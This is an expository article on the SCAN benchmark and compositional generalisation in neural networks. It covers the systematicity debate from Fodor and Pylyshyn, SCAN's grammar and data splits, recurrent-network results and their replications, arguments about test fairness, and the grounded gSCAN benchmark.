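# SCAN, compositional generalisation and trust in instruction-following AI

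## Systematicity and the SCAN task

SCAN is a small artificial language of movement commands, each with exactly one correct sequence of actions. The correct response to "jump twice", for example, is JUMP JUMP. Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced SCAN in *Generalization without Systematicity* to test whether a neural network can carry out a command that combines familiar words in a way it has never seen. A network might see "jump", "run" and "run twice" during training and then face "jump twice" for the first time in the test. Compositional generalisation means correctly handling new combinations like this one, whose parts and rules all appeared in training.

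In SCAN, experimenters know every possible command and its correct answer, so they can choose exactly which combinations to withhold from training. The first networks tested failed the hardest versions of the task almost completely, and researchers have argued since about whether the fault lay in the networks, the training data or the test. This matters beyond SCAN's toy language because people now give AI models combinations of instructions that nobody has tried. Developers can test some of these in advance, but trusting a model with the rest depends on whether its success on the tested combinations extends to untested ones.

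### The argument of 1988

The test is based on a much older idea, the principle of compositionality. In the standard form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), the principle is that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts determine its meaning. Anyone who knows what "kitten" and "sleeps" mean, and how English joins a subject to a verb, can understand "the kitten sleeps". Idioms are the usual exception, since knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean is little help in understanding "the man kicked the bucket".

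The principle of compositionality can be a claim about a language or about its speakers. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) stress this difference in *From Frege to chatGPT*. A language may allow a compositional description even if a particular speaker processes it differently, for instance by memorising whole sentences. SCAN is compositional by design, so the dispute is only about whether a network processes it compositionally.

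Two abilities of human speakers make the psychological claim attractive. Productivity is the ability to handle expressions longer than any seen before. Systematicity means that anyone who understands "run", "run twice" and "jump" also understands "jump twice". A speaker can have one ability without the other. Speakers of a language with only a hundred sentences, each three words long, would have no scope for productivity but might be perfectly systematic. A learner might also follow "walk and walk and walk" to any length without knowing what to do with a new verb.

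In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units whose weighted connections change with learning. They based their argument on systematicity, which they thought nobody could plausibly deny. They set productivity aside because a connectionist could simply deny that human abilities are unbounded.

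Their argument starts from the observation that nobody knows how to say in English that John loves the girl without also knowing how to say that the girl loves John. A traveller learning from a phrase book could memorise the entry for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and still not know how to put Uncle Arthur's cat on Granny's mat, because one can learn any entry without the others. Speakers differ from the traveller because sentences have parts. If "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, "loves" is a transitive verb, and English allows the pattern noun phrase, verb, noun phrase, then a speaker who has the words and the pattern gets four sentences at once. Fodor and Pylyshyn made the same inference about thought. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so the two mental representations must share parts too. That amounts to a language of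 thought, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes as a mental language whose words combine into meaningful sentences.

Connectionist networks, on this view, have no such parts. One node may stand for "P and Q and R" and another for "P and Q", but the theorist supplies those labels, and nothing inside the first node corresponds to the second. A modeller can therefore build a network that infers P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q". A network could turn out to be systematic, but being a network would not guarantee it. Russin and colleagues present the argument as a dilemma. If networks cannot reproduce systematic behaviour, they are bad models of the mind. If a network can, it merely implements a symbol-manipulating system, and connectionism adds nothing at the level of psychology.

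Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, replied that the argument proves too much. It applies to every network, including those wired up to run a symbolic program, yet all sides agree that such networks exist and can be compositional, so the argument must contain an error. Chalmers placed the error in the step from networks with one unit per concept to networks in which a concept is a pattern across many units. If "John", "loves" and "the girl" each have one fixed unit, "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" activate the same units and become indistinguishable. A pattern over many units can change with a word's role. In Jeffrey Elman's simple recurrent network, an ancestor of the networks in the SCAN experiments, "Mary hit John" and "John hit Mary" produce different patterns of activation. Chalmers conceded that this makes compositional representation possible but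 does not guarantee it.

Another reply is that symbolic architectures don't guarantee systematicity either. A programmer can write a classical program that recognises "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John", depending on which rules go into it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism concludes that neither architecture explains systematicity without further assumptions about the processing. If that is right, and it seems hard to resist, then we can infer little about whether a system will be systematic from the fact that it is a neural network, and have to train it and test it to find out.

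The philosopher Gareth Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine to make a hundred sentences. A speaker might understand them by knowing twenty word meanings and a rule for joining them, or by knowing a hundred separate facts, and nobody could tell which from those sentences alone. As Russin and colleagues recount it, Evans proposed introducing a new name in a single sentence and seeing whether the speaker understands it with the other nine predicates. Robert Hadley later proposed a similar test for networks. He thought recognising a new sequence of familiar words was too easy, and that a convincing network would have to cope with "Mary loves John" even if "Mary" had never been a subject in training.

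Such tests still examine only behaviour. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes process compositionality, in which the system computes meanings from parts, from outcome compositionality, in which its inputs and outputs look as though it did. A SCAN score is evidence about outcome compositionality, and any conclusion about the process needs a further argument.

### The commands and their meanings

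SCAN stands for a simplified version of the CommAI Navigation tasks, an earlier set of exercises for learning machines. It has a vocabulary of 13 words ("walk", "look", "run", "jump", "turn", "left", "right", "opposite", "around", "twice", "thrice", "and" and "after") and six actions (WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP, LTURN and RTURN). A primitive is a basic word that maps to one action, such as "jump" to JUMP. Lake and Baroni also treat the two-word commands "turn left" and "turn right" as primitive because each stands for a single action.

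A grammar of 18 rules determines which strings of words are commands. It builds them in layers, and the layers are small enough to count:

1. A verb phrase is one of the four verbs alone (4 phrases), a verb or "turn" with a direction, as in "jump left" (10), the same with "opposite" in the middle, as in "jump opposite left" (10), or the same with "around" (10). That makes 34.
2. Each verb phrase can stand as it is or take "twice" or "thrice" at the end, which gives 3 × 34 = 102 phrases.
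3. A command is one of those phrases alone, or two of them joined by "and" or by "after". The total is 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910.

The grammar has no recursion, meaning that no phrase can contain another phrase of its own type. English phrases can, as in "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat". SCAN therefore has no "jump twice thrice" or "walk and run and jump", and the number of possible commands is finite. The layering also removes an ambiguity. "Jump and walk twice" could ask for one jump or two in English, but in SCAN "twice" applies only to the phrase directly before it, never to a pair joined by "and", so the only correct response is JUMP WALK WALK.

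A second set of rules, the interpretation function, turns each command into actions. In the table, *u* stands for any of the four verbs and *x* for any phrase that the grammar allows in that position. The rules for "right" are the same, with RTURN in place of LTURN.

| Command | Actions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *u* left | LTURN, then *u* | "jump left": LTURN JUMP |
| *u* opposite left | LTURN LTURN, then *u* | "jump opposite left": LTURN LTURN JUMP |
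| *u* around left | LTURN and *u*, four times over | "jump around left": LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP |
| turn left | LTURN | |
| turn opposite left | LTURN LTURN | |
| turn around left | LTURN LTURN LTURN LTURN | |
| *x* twice | the actions of *x*, two times | "turn left twice": LTURN LTURN |
| *x* thrice | the actions of *x*, three times | "jump thrice": JUMP JUMP JUMP |
| *x*₁ and *x*₂ | the actions of *x*₁, then those of *x*₂ | "walk and run": WALK RUN |
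| *x*₁ after *x*₂ | the actions of *x*₂, then those of *x*₁ | "walk after run": RUN WALK |

"Opposite" and "around" are easy to confuse. For "opposite", the agent turns to face backwards and then performs the action once, while for "around" it makes four quarter turns and performs the action after each one.

With mirror images and the four verbs included, the function has twenty rules, and they suffice for all 20,910 commands. Take "jump around left twice after walk opposite right":

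1. The word "after" divides the command into "jump around left twice" and "walk opposite right", and its rule puts the actions of the later phrase first.
2. "Walk opposite right" gives two right turns and a step: RTURN RTURN WALK.
3. "Jump around left" gives LTURN JUMP four times, which is eight actions.
4. "Twice" repeats those eight actions, which makes sixteen.
5. Joining the results of steps 2 and 4 gives the full answer, 19 actions long:

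RTURN RTURN WALK LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP

Each step used only a single word and the results for the phrases that the word combines, so none required having seen the whole command before, or even its first half.

### Training a network and marking its answers

Lake and Baroni tested sequence-to-sequence models, networks that map one string of symbols to another. These models were then standard in machine translation, and SCAN is in effect a translation task from commands to actions. An encoder processes the command one word at a time and summarises it in a list of numbers called the hidden state. The state after word *t* depends on the previous state and that word: *h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *w*ₜ). When the command ends, the last state passes to a decoder, which outputs one action at a time. Each action depends on the decoder's own current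 state, which depends on its previous state and the previous action. The decoder stops when it produces a special end symbol. Some versions add attention, which lets the decoder use the encoder's state at every word, not only the last.

The network begins with random connection weights. In each training step, it receives a command and produces actions, and a standard procedure compares these with the correct actions and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Each SCAN experiment repeated this step 100,000 times. The network never receives the grammar, the table of rules, or any indication that "twice" is a modifier or that a command has parts. It must therefore have extracted any rules it has from the pairs of commands and correct actions.

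Testing a network on the pairs it was trained on would show only whether it had memorised them. Experimenters therefore divide the data into training and test examples. The rule for dividing the data, called a split, determines which combinations are absent from training. Changing only the split can make the test much easier or harder for the same network and language.

Exact match, the usual way of marking, counts an output as right only if every symbol is right. An answer to the worked example with 18 correct actions and one wrong one scores zero. This suits a language in which each command has a single correct response, but it is harsher on long answers than on short ones. A network that got each action right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would produce a perfect 19-action answer about 83% of the time, but a perfect 48-action answer, the longest in SCAN, only about 62% of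 the time. A low score on long commands may therefore come from occasional errors on individual actions as well as from a missing rule.

### The four original splits

A learner that had worked out the twenty rules would find all four splits easy, because each training set contains examples of every rule. The splits differ in how well a learner could do without the rules, by relying on similarity to training examples.

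The random split assigns 80% of the commands to training and the rest to testing. TensorFlow's *scan*, a catalogue page for the dataset, lists 16,728 training commands and 4,182 test commands. The test commands themselves are new, but almost everything else about them appears in training. One test command in the original experiment was "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice". Each half appeared in 83 training commands, in the same position beside "after", so the network only had to combine two halves that had appeared separately in training.

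In the length split, the training set holds all 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions, and the test set holds the other 3,920, which need 24 to 48 (no command needs exactly 23). The worked example needs 19 actions, so it is in the training set, while "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" needs 25 and is in the test set. Lake and Baroni measured length in actions because the number of words in a command varies so little, from one to nine. Some test commands are short, such as "jump around left thrice", which has four words but needs 24 actions.

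As that command shows, the split also tests new combinations of modifiers, which its name doesn't suggest. Any verb except "turn" needs 24 actions when combined with "around", a direction and "thrice", so no such phrase occurs in training, alone or joined to another. The learner sees "jump around left twice", "jump left thrice" and "turn around left thrice", but never "jump around left thrice". By a count from the grammar, 3,144 of the 3,920 test commands contain one of these unseen phrases. The split is usually taken as a test of productivity, which it is to a limited extent, but most of its items test both productivity and new combinations. Neither would be difficult for a learner that used rules, since the rule for "thrice" is the same whether the phrase before it yields one action or eight. A person doing the task aloud might well lose count, but Fodor and Pylyshyn would attribute that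 to limits of memory and attention rather than ignorance of the rule, because pencil and paper can correct it.

The add-jump split is the closest to Evans's test and to the thought experiment about "jump twice". The training set contains the command "jump" by itself and every command without the word, of which the grammar generates 13,203. The test set contains the 7,706 longer commands that include "jump", including the worked example. To make sure the networks learned "jump" well, Lake and Baroni repeated the one-word command until it made up about a tenth of all training presentations. This training is all a rule-user needs, because "jump" means JUMP and "twice" repeats whatever precedes it.

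That reasoning leaves out a condition on systematicity, though. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, someone who understands "the kitten sleeps" will understand "the puppy sleeps" if they also know that "kitten" and "puppy" are related in the relevant ways. The add-jump split gives a learner little evidence that "jump" and "walk" are related like this. Lake and Baroni themselves granted that the network might lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. The data do provide some evidence, because the only other one-word commands, "walk", "look" and "run", all combine freely with every modifier, and the natural guess is that "jump" does too. But no training example rules out a language in which "jump" is an exception, and English speakers may find the answer obvious partly because they already know what jumping is.

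The turn-left split isolates "turn left" in the same way. The training set contains "turn left" alone and every command without that phrase, while the test set contains the 1,208 longer commands that include it, such as "turn left twice" and "run and turn left". "Turn around left" and "turn opposite left" stay in training because another word separates "turn" from "left". Lake and Baroni did not make splits for the other primitives because "turn right" occurs in exactly the same constructions as "turn left", and "walk", "run" and "look" occur in the same ones as "jump".

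The turn-left and add-jump splits pose the same problem for a system that applies rules, but perhaps not for a network, because their training outputs differ. In the add-jump split, the action JUMP occurs in training only as the whole answer to a one-word command. In the turn-left split, LTURN occurs throughout the training set, since "walk left" requires LTURN WALK and "run around left" requires four left turns, each followed by a run. The network is therefore trained on many longer answers that contain LTURN, but on none that contain JUMP.

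## Recurrent networks on held-out commands, 2017–2018

Lake and Baroni tested 180 network designs on each of the four splits, because a single network might fail SCAN only through a poor choice of size or training setting. All were recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from word to word. The simple recurrent network, Elman's design, recomputes its whole state at every word. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU) add gates, learned controls on how much of the old state is kept at each step, so that information can last longer. Lake and Baroni built all three types with and without attention, with one or two layers, with 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 units per layer, and with three levels of dropout, which disables random units during training to discourage memorisation. The 180 designs covered every combination of these options.

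They trained each design five times from different random starting weights, for a total of 3,600 runs over the four splits (23 did not finish). Each run presented 100,000 commands drawn at random from the training set, so each training command in the random split appeared about six times. The scores below are averages over five runs. The first column gives the score of the best design for each split, and the second gives the score of the design that did best across all the splits, a two-layer LSTM with 200 units per layer, no attention and heavy dropout.

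| Split | Best of the 180 designs | Two-layer LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Length | 20.8% | 13.8% |
| Turn-left | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| Add-jump | 1.2% | 0.08% |

The networks had learned their training commands. The two-layer LSTM got more than 99.5% of them right in each of the main experiments, and the design with the best test score on each split got at least 95%. The first column slightly overstates the networks' performance, because it reports whichever of 180 designs scored highest on the test commands. This makes the failures on the length and add-jump splits more convincing, since even the best of the 180 designs failed.

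### The random and length splits

LSTMs and GRUs could do the random split without attention, but the best simple recurrent network without it scored under 1.5% and did equally badly on the training commands. With attention, simple recurrent networks averaged 59.7%, with scores ranging from 18.4% to 94.0% depending on the design.

Lake and Baroni then retrained the two-layer LSTM on much smaller random samples of the 20,910 commands, keeping the number of presentations at 100,000. With 1% of the commands in training, about 210 examples, it got about 5% of new commands right. With 2% it got about 54% right, and with 4%, fewer than 850 examples, it got about 93% right.

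This is impressive, but the network never had to interpret an unfamiliar phrase. It only had to put two familiar ones together with "and" or "after". Nearly every SCAN command joins two of the 102 phrases that the grammar allows, so even a small sample contains most phrases several times. Lake and Baroni found that every phrase in the test commands also occurred in the 2% training sample of about 420 commands, eight times on average. Familiar phrases were not enough by themselves, though, because the network failed with the 1% sample even though all but one of the test phrases occurred in it, about four times each.

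In the length split, training commands require at most 22 actions and test commands at least 24. The best design was a GRU with attention and a single layer of only 50 units. Lake and Baroni also analysed the errors of the two-layer LSTM by number of actions and number of words. Nearly all its successes were at the short end of the test range, with a sharp drop between 25 and 26 actions that they called striking. It succeeded only on some of the commands with eight or nine words, the longest in SCAN. In training, every answer of 20 or more actions had belonged to a command of eight or nine words, so the successes were the test items most similar to training items.

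The phrases missing from training in this split, such as "jump around left thrice", probably explain both patterns. Only 776 of the 3,920 test commands contain none of these phrases, and all 776 have eight or nine words. Of these, 584 need 24 or 25 actions and none need 26. A network that solved only the 776 would score 19.8%, close to the best design's 20.8%, and one that solved only the 584 would score 14.9%, against the LSTM's 13.8%. The low scores therefore look less like a general inability to produce long answers than the name of the split suggests.

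Lake and Baroni tested whether the networks were failing because they stopped too early. They gave the decoder the correct length of the answer, and whenever it chose the end symbol too soon, they took its second choice instead. The LSTM's score rose only from 13.8% to 23.6%, but the GRU's rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. Even if the GRU solved all 776 commands with familiar phrases, it must also have solved about half of the others. It could therefore often continue with "around" a third time when it was kept from stopping. Stopping too early caused much of the GRU's failure, though the results don't show this for the LSTM.

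Even with this help, the GRU's accuracy fell from 95.76% on 24-action answers to 22.8% on 48-action answers. If its errors were only occasional independent slips, doubling the length would have lowered accuracy to about 92% (0.9576²). The 48-action commands are also harder because each consists of two phrases with both "around" and "thrice", while almost none of the 24-action commands contains even one such phrase.

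Lake and Baroni also ruled out the decoder's search method as the main cause of the errors. The decoder picks the most probable action at each step, which can miss a sequence that is more probable as a whole. But for almost every error, the network assigned its wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one.

### "Turn left" and "jump"

The turn-left and add-jump splits both isolate a primitive, but the two-layer LSTM scored 90.0% on turn-left and 0.08% on add-jump. Lake and Baroni attribute the difference to the training answers, which often include LTURN in the turn-left split but contain JUMP only by itself in the add-jump split. The decoder in the add-jump split is therefore never trained to produce JUMP after another action, or anything but the end symbol after JUMP.

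The errors fit this account. In the LSTM run with the median score, the network got only two of the 7,706 test commands right: "jump and run opposite right" and "jump and walk around left thrice". Both answers begin with a single JUMP, the only position in which the network had ever produced it. Yet the network got "jump and run" wrong, though that command has the same form and is shorter than either.

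The turn-left errors are in some ways more revealing, because they come from a network that seems to have succeeded. The median run made 45 errors in 1,208 test commands. All 45 were on commands that join two phrases, one of which was plain "turn left" (22 cases) or "turn left thrice" (23 cases). The network executed "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but not "jump right and turn left". Lake and Baroni remark that it is hard to imagine a person who understands the first command and not the second. The network also executed "turn left thrice and turn left" correctly, although that command contains both of the phrases found in the failed commands.

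The runs also varied a good deal around the average. A run with 45 errors scores 96.3%, so for the five runs to average 90.0%, the two weakest must have averaged roughly 80%. Networks with the same design and training commands differed in how systematic they became, depending on their random starting weights.

To see how the network represented the word "jump", Lake and Baroni compared hidden states. The encoder's last state is a list of numbers that represents the whole command. They measured the similarity of two such lists, **a** and **b**, by their cosine, **a** · **b** / (|**a**| |**b**|), which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. For each of several commands, they looked for the most similar commands in the training set. The nearest to "run" was "look", with a cosine of 0.73, followed by "walk" at 0.65. The nearest to "jump" were "run"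 at 0.15 and "walk" at 0.13. "Run twice" had a cosine of 0.72 with "look twice", while the nearest command to "jump twice" was "walk and walk", at 0.19.

So the network represented "run", "look" and "walk" similarly, while "jump" had almost no close neighbours. In the random split, where "jump" occurs in all kinds of commands, its neighbours resembled those of "run", so the word itself was not the cause. Lake and Baroni infer that the network could not extend "twice" from "run" to "jump" because it had never linked the two verbs. That is plausible, but similarity between states is only correlational evidence, and they did not test whether moving the state for "jump" closer to the others would correct the behaviour.

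### How many examples of "jump" the networks needed

If the network failed only because it lacked evidence that jumping is an action like walking, a few examples should fix the problem. Lake and Baroni added some longer "jump" commands to the training set of an LSTM with attention, the design that had done best on the add-jump split. As before, they repeated the "jump" items so that these made up 10% of presentations. The network got 38.3% of the remaining longer "jump" commands right when eight were added, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32.

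A learner that applies rules should need only one example, such as "jump twice", to infer that "jump" combines like the other verbs, and its accuracy should then rise at once to nearly 100%. The gradual climb suggests that the network was accumulating evidence about particular patterns. But 32 commands are a tiny fraction of the 7,706, so the network still generalised strongly from modest data, though more gradually than a learner that applies rules would.

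The exact scores depend heavily on the network and its training. In *Still Not Systematic After All These Years* (2017), the first version of their paper, Lake and Baroni reported that eight examples gave only 15.3% with the two-layer LSTM. In *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), Bastings, Baroni and colleagues reran the SCAN experiments with more careful training. They set aside a tenth of the training examples and used them to choose when to stop, because a network might pass its best point before the end of a fixed 100,000 presentations. Their GRU with attention scored 12.5% on the add-jump split, averaged over three runs with a standard deviation of 6.6 points. Adding one longer "jump" command to the training data raised this to 58.2%, and adding eight raised it to 88.0%.

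These results weaken the argument from the slow curve. The better-trained networks learned far more from one example than Lake and Baroni's had, though still less than a rule-user would. They still failed with no examples and on the length split, where the GRU got 18.1%. On the turn-left split, the GRU averaged only 59.1%, with a standard deviation of 16.8 points, another sign that success there was fragile.

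Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018) found in *Memorize or generalize?* that luck also mattered in a different task, which required networks to chain lookup tables. They trained ordinary recurrent networks from many random starting points, and a small but non-negligible proportion reached partly compositional solutions. Five runs per design could easily miss solutions that rare.

### A new word in translation

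SCAN has only 13 words, so findings from it might not carry over to real languages. Lake and Baroni therefore ran a small translation experiment. They trained an LSTM with attention on 10,000 short English sentences, all beginning with phrases such as "I am" or "they are", paired with their French translations. On 1,180 other sentences it reached a BLEU score of 28.6, which they considered respectable (BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100).

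They then trained a fresh network on the same data plus 1,000 copies of "I am daxy", with the translation "je suis daxiste". They tested it on eight new sentences containing the invented adjective, including "you are daxy", "he is not daxy" and "I am very daxy". Each construction appeared in the training data with an average of 22 different predicates, but the network translated only "he is daxy" correctly. With "tired", it got all eight constructions right, although only one of them had appeared with that word in training. But "tired" had appeared in 80 different constructions. As with "jump", the variety of contexts mattered, not the number of repetitions, since 100 copies of "I am daxy" gave the same result as 1,000.

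Eight sentences are very few, and Lake and Baroni presented the experiment as a proof of concept. A later replication weakens it as evidence of a near-total failure. When Bastings and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own training procedure, a GRU with attention translated 70.8% of the "daxy" sentences into French correctly, against 12.5% in the original. From French to English, it got 54.2%. Bastings and colleagues give the original network's lack of attention as one reason for the gap, but Lake and Baroni describe that network as having attention, so the cause is unclear.

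### The "around right" split

In *Rearranging the Familiar*, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) concede that the add-jump failure is arguably more a failure to learn a new word from a single context than strictly a failure of compositionality. Networks might still be able to combine words they know well, so they tested this by holding out combinations of such words from training. Their main split, usually called the "around right" split, removes every command in which a verb precedes "around right". The training set still contains "walk right", "jump around left" and many other commands with "around" and "right", so the network must work out "jump around right" from those.

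Loula and colleagues used the two-layer LSTM from the earlier experiments, again with five runs and 100,000 presentations. They held out three other combinations for comparison. In all four splits they also dropped the matching commands with "turn", such as "turn around right", from the training and test sets, because accuracy was consistently higher without them.

| Held out of training | Test commands | Accuracy (± standard deviation) |
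|---|---|---|
| "jump around right" only | 1,173 | 98.43% ± 0.54 |
| any verb with "opposite right" | 4,476 | 47.62% ± 17.72 |
| any verb with "right" directly after it | 4,476 | 23.49% ± 8.09 |
| any verb with "around right" | 4,476 | 2.46% ± 2.68 |

A network whose training included "walk around right", "run around right" and "look around right" had almost no difficulty with "jump around right". A network trained without any verb followed by "around right" failed almost completely. Its 15,225 training commands, as counted in TensorFlow's catalogue, contained the same words in other combinations, so unfamiliar words cannot explain the failure.

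Length alone does not explain the failures either. The held-out phrases in the third row, such as "run right", are the shortest that combine a verb with "right", and the network had been trained on the longer "run opposite right" and "run around right". It still failed on about three quarters of the test commands. Length may contribute to the gap between "opposite right" and "around right", which Loula and colleagues attribute to memory because "around" requires four repetitions. One error in the "around right" split supports this explanation, as the network made one of the four turns in "walk around right" to the left. However, it correctly executed "jump right after walk around right", which contains the same phrase.

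The split does require more than the add-jump split. SCAN's interpretation function has separate rules for "around left" and "around right", and with the "turn" commands gone too, no training example illustrates the second. A learner that had memorised every other rule exactly would still have to infer this one by analogy, from the fact that "left" and "right" are mirror images everywhere else. Most people would presumably make that inference, but it yields a new rule, whereas "jump twice" only requires applying an old rule to a new word.

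Loula and colleagues ran two further experiments to see how much help the network needed. In the first, they trained it with "look around right" in all its combinations, about 1,100 extra commands, and tested it only on "jump around right". It generalised almost perfectly. In the second, they added such commands gradually. Accuracy reached about 70% with 64 of them and peaked at 512. As with the "jump" curve, the network could carry a pattern from one verb to another, but it learned the pattern from examples rather than deriving it from the meanings of "around" and "right".

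### What the authors concluded

Lake and Baroni concluded that recurrent networks could not extract systematic rules with variables from their training data. An example is translate(*x* twice) = translate(*x*) translate(*x*). A network that had this rule and then learned translate("jump") could translate "jump twice" with no further training. They suggested that the lack of such rules may be one reason neural networks need so much data, whereas a person can use a newly learned adjective at once in any number of sentences. The experiments are consistent with that suggestion but do not measure how much data a systematic network would save.

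They also anticipated the obvious objection that the failures only confirmed a textbook principle, since statistical learning methods assume that training and test data come from the same distribution, and the harder SCAN splits deliberately break that assumption. They answered that people generalise across such differences when they have learned the rules behind the data, and that the training and test sets are much alike at the level of rules. Neither paper tested human learners, so the claim about people rested on their own confidence in it. There is a separate dispute over whether SCAN is a fair test of a network.

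Lake and Baroni called the scores on the random and turn-left splits an important positive result, because these showed under controlled conditions that the networks could make powerful generalisations to commands they had never seen. Loula and colleagues were similarly impressed that the network could learn a phrase from its use with a single verb and then apply it to the others. Neither group could explain how the networks did this without rules. Lake and Baroni left that question for future work, and pointed out that human language also has many patterns that algebraic rules do not easily explain.

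## What SCAN leaves out, and the tests that followed, 2018–2023

Bastings and colleagues, whose better-trained networks needed only a few examples of "jump", also objected to SCAN itself. The actions for one phrase in a SCAN command never depend on the actions for another, so a network that can keep its place in the command and count repetitions doesn't need to track its earlier output. It could score well by translating the command one phrase at a time. That strategy would work badly in a task where each word of the answer constrains the next.

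### Running SCAN in reverse

To test this, Bastings and colleagues removed the previous action from the decoder's input. They also built NACS, which reverses every SCAN pair, so the network reads a sequence of actions and must write a command that produces it. Any such command counts as correct. For instance, "walk and run" and "run after walk" both produce WALK RUN. A decoder that has written "walk" must continue with "and", while one that has written "run" must continue with "after", so the correct next word depends on the one it has already written.

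The table gives the scores of their GRU with attention, with and without the previous output as an input.

| Split | SCAN, with | SCAN, without | NACS, with | NACS, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 51.2% |
| Length | 18.1% | 17.8% | 17.2% | 2.0% |
| Turn-left | 59.1% | 90.8% | 55.9% | 16.9% |
| Add-jump | 12.5% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The simpler decoder matched the full decoder on SCAN's random split and was much more accurate on the turn-left split, perhaps because the full decoder had picked up accidental patterns in the order of the training actions. On NACS, its accuracy was about half the full decoder's or lower in every test where the full decoder scored above zero. Simplifying the decoder did not always help on SCAN either, since removing the same input from an LSTM with attention reduced its accuracy on the turn-left split from 83.8% to 57.6%.

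So a perfect score on the random split is weak evidence of composition. But this objection doesn't explain why the networks failed the add-jump split, since a learner that moved a pointer along the command and knew that "jump" means JUMP would pass it. NACS tests memory as well as composition, so a low score could come from a failure of either. With 32 longer "jump" commands in training, the full GRU got 99.6% on SCAN and 42.0% on NACS, and that gap may have nothing to do with systematicity. Bastings and colleagues considered NACS closer to realistic tasks such as translation, but in their English–French experiment the simpler decoder lost only about two BLEU points (30.2 against 32.1), far less than it lost on NACS.

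### What makes a test fair

A network can also fail because its training data did not determine the right answer. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, proposed a formal way to rule this out. They treat each example as a tree with words as leaves, where every higher node applies a function to the values of the nodes below it. They define fairness using a simple learner that keeps a lookup table for each node. During training, it receives the correct value at every node and stores each input with its output. A training set is fair if this learner can then perform the whole task perfectly. This is guaranteed if every input that a node's function can receive appears at that node in some training example.

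Fair training data can omit many whole sentences. In a small example from logic, Geiger and colleagues need only four of eight formulas for training. The "if–then" function takes only two input values, true and false, and "not true" has the same value as "false". The learner can therefore handle a new phrase if the phrase's value has already appeared in training.

In the add-jump split, the node for "twice" in "jump twice" applies its function to JUMP, the value of "jump". In training this function receives WALK, RUN, LOOK and many longer sequences but never JUMP, so the table has no entry for JUMP and the item is unfair. If SCAN had a second word for the same action, such as "hop", and the training set contained "hop twice", the table would have the entry and "jump twice" would be fair.

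That is a demanding standard for a task like SCAN. A lookup table can only return answers it has stored, so every command whose full action sequence is missing from training counts as unfair. This includes the whole length split and part of the random split. Ordinary networks score close to 100% on the random split, so commands that are unfair in this sense can still be learnable.

Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, interpret the definition more generously. They count a new input to a function as fair if it has the same logical form as the inputs the function received in training. "Jump twice" is then fair, since JUMP is a single action, as WALK is. Some items are still unfair, such as "The cake on the table burned" in COGS, a test of mapping English sentences to logical formulas. Phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur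 in the COGS training set only as objects. The function that joins a subject to a verb phrase has therefore received "the cake", whose formula contains one noun, but never a subject whose formula contains two nouns and a relation between them.

Moisio and colleagues object that Geiger and colleagues' fairness condition is too strict as a requirement for a reasonable test. They note that Geiger and colleagues first present the condition as sufficient for fairness, then call it minimal, as though it were also necessary. People readily understand a sentence whose subject has a structure they have never met in that position, and a test of human-like generalisation may require the same of a network. This seems right, but it changes what a failure means. Missing information can't explain a failure on a fair test, whereas a network that fails an unfair one may have filled in the missing information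 differently from an English speaker.

Geiger and colleagues also showed that fair data are not always enough. They generated 500,000 training pairs of sentences with words such as "every", "some" and "no", and trained networks to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The data were provably fair and included the correct values for the intermediate phrases. Four standard networks scored between 47% and 54% on new pairs, although one of them, an LSTM, got 98% of its training pairs right. Two networks whose wiring followed the tree reached 80% and 90%. Missing information therefore cannot explain every failure of this kind. But when they withheld the intermediate values, which SCAN never supplies, all the networks failed.

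### Commands in a grid world

In SCAN, "walk left" always means the same thing, because there is no world for the command to refer to. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) added one in gSCAN ("grounded SCAN"), a test that places an agent on a grid with coloured circles, squares and cylinders of four sizes. A typical command is "walk to the small circle", and the answer is the sequence of steps and turns that takes the agent there. Which circle is small depends on the other circles on the grid. Some commands add an adverb, such as "cautiously", which requires the agent to look both ways before every step.

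The baseline network processed the command with an LSTM and the grid with a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition. Its decoder attended to both. It scored 97.7% on test examples that differed from the training examples only in the layout of the grid. The table gives its scores on the eight systematic splits, averaged over three runs.

| What training leaves out | Accuracy (± standard deviation) |
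|---|---|
| references to yellow squares by colour | 55.0% ± 39.4 |
| red squares as the target | 23.5% ± 21.8 |
| targets to the south-west of the agent | 0.0% |
| circles of size 2 described as "small" | 35.0% ± 2.4 |
| pushing squares of size 3 | 92.5% ± 6.8 |
| "cautiously", except in one example | 0.0% |
| "pull" together with "while spinning" | 22.7% ± 4.6 |
| answers of more than 15 actions | 2.1% ± 0.1 |

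Ruis and colleagues count only the pushing split as a success. Objects of sizes 3 and 4 are heavy and need two pushes to move one cell. The network had pulled squares of size 3 in training, and it generalised correctly to pushing them as heavy objects.

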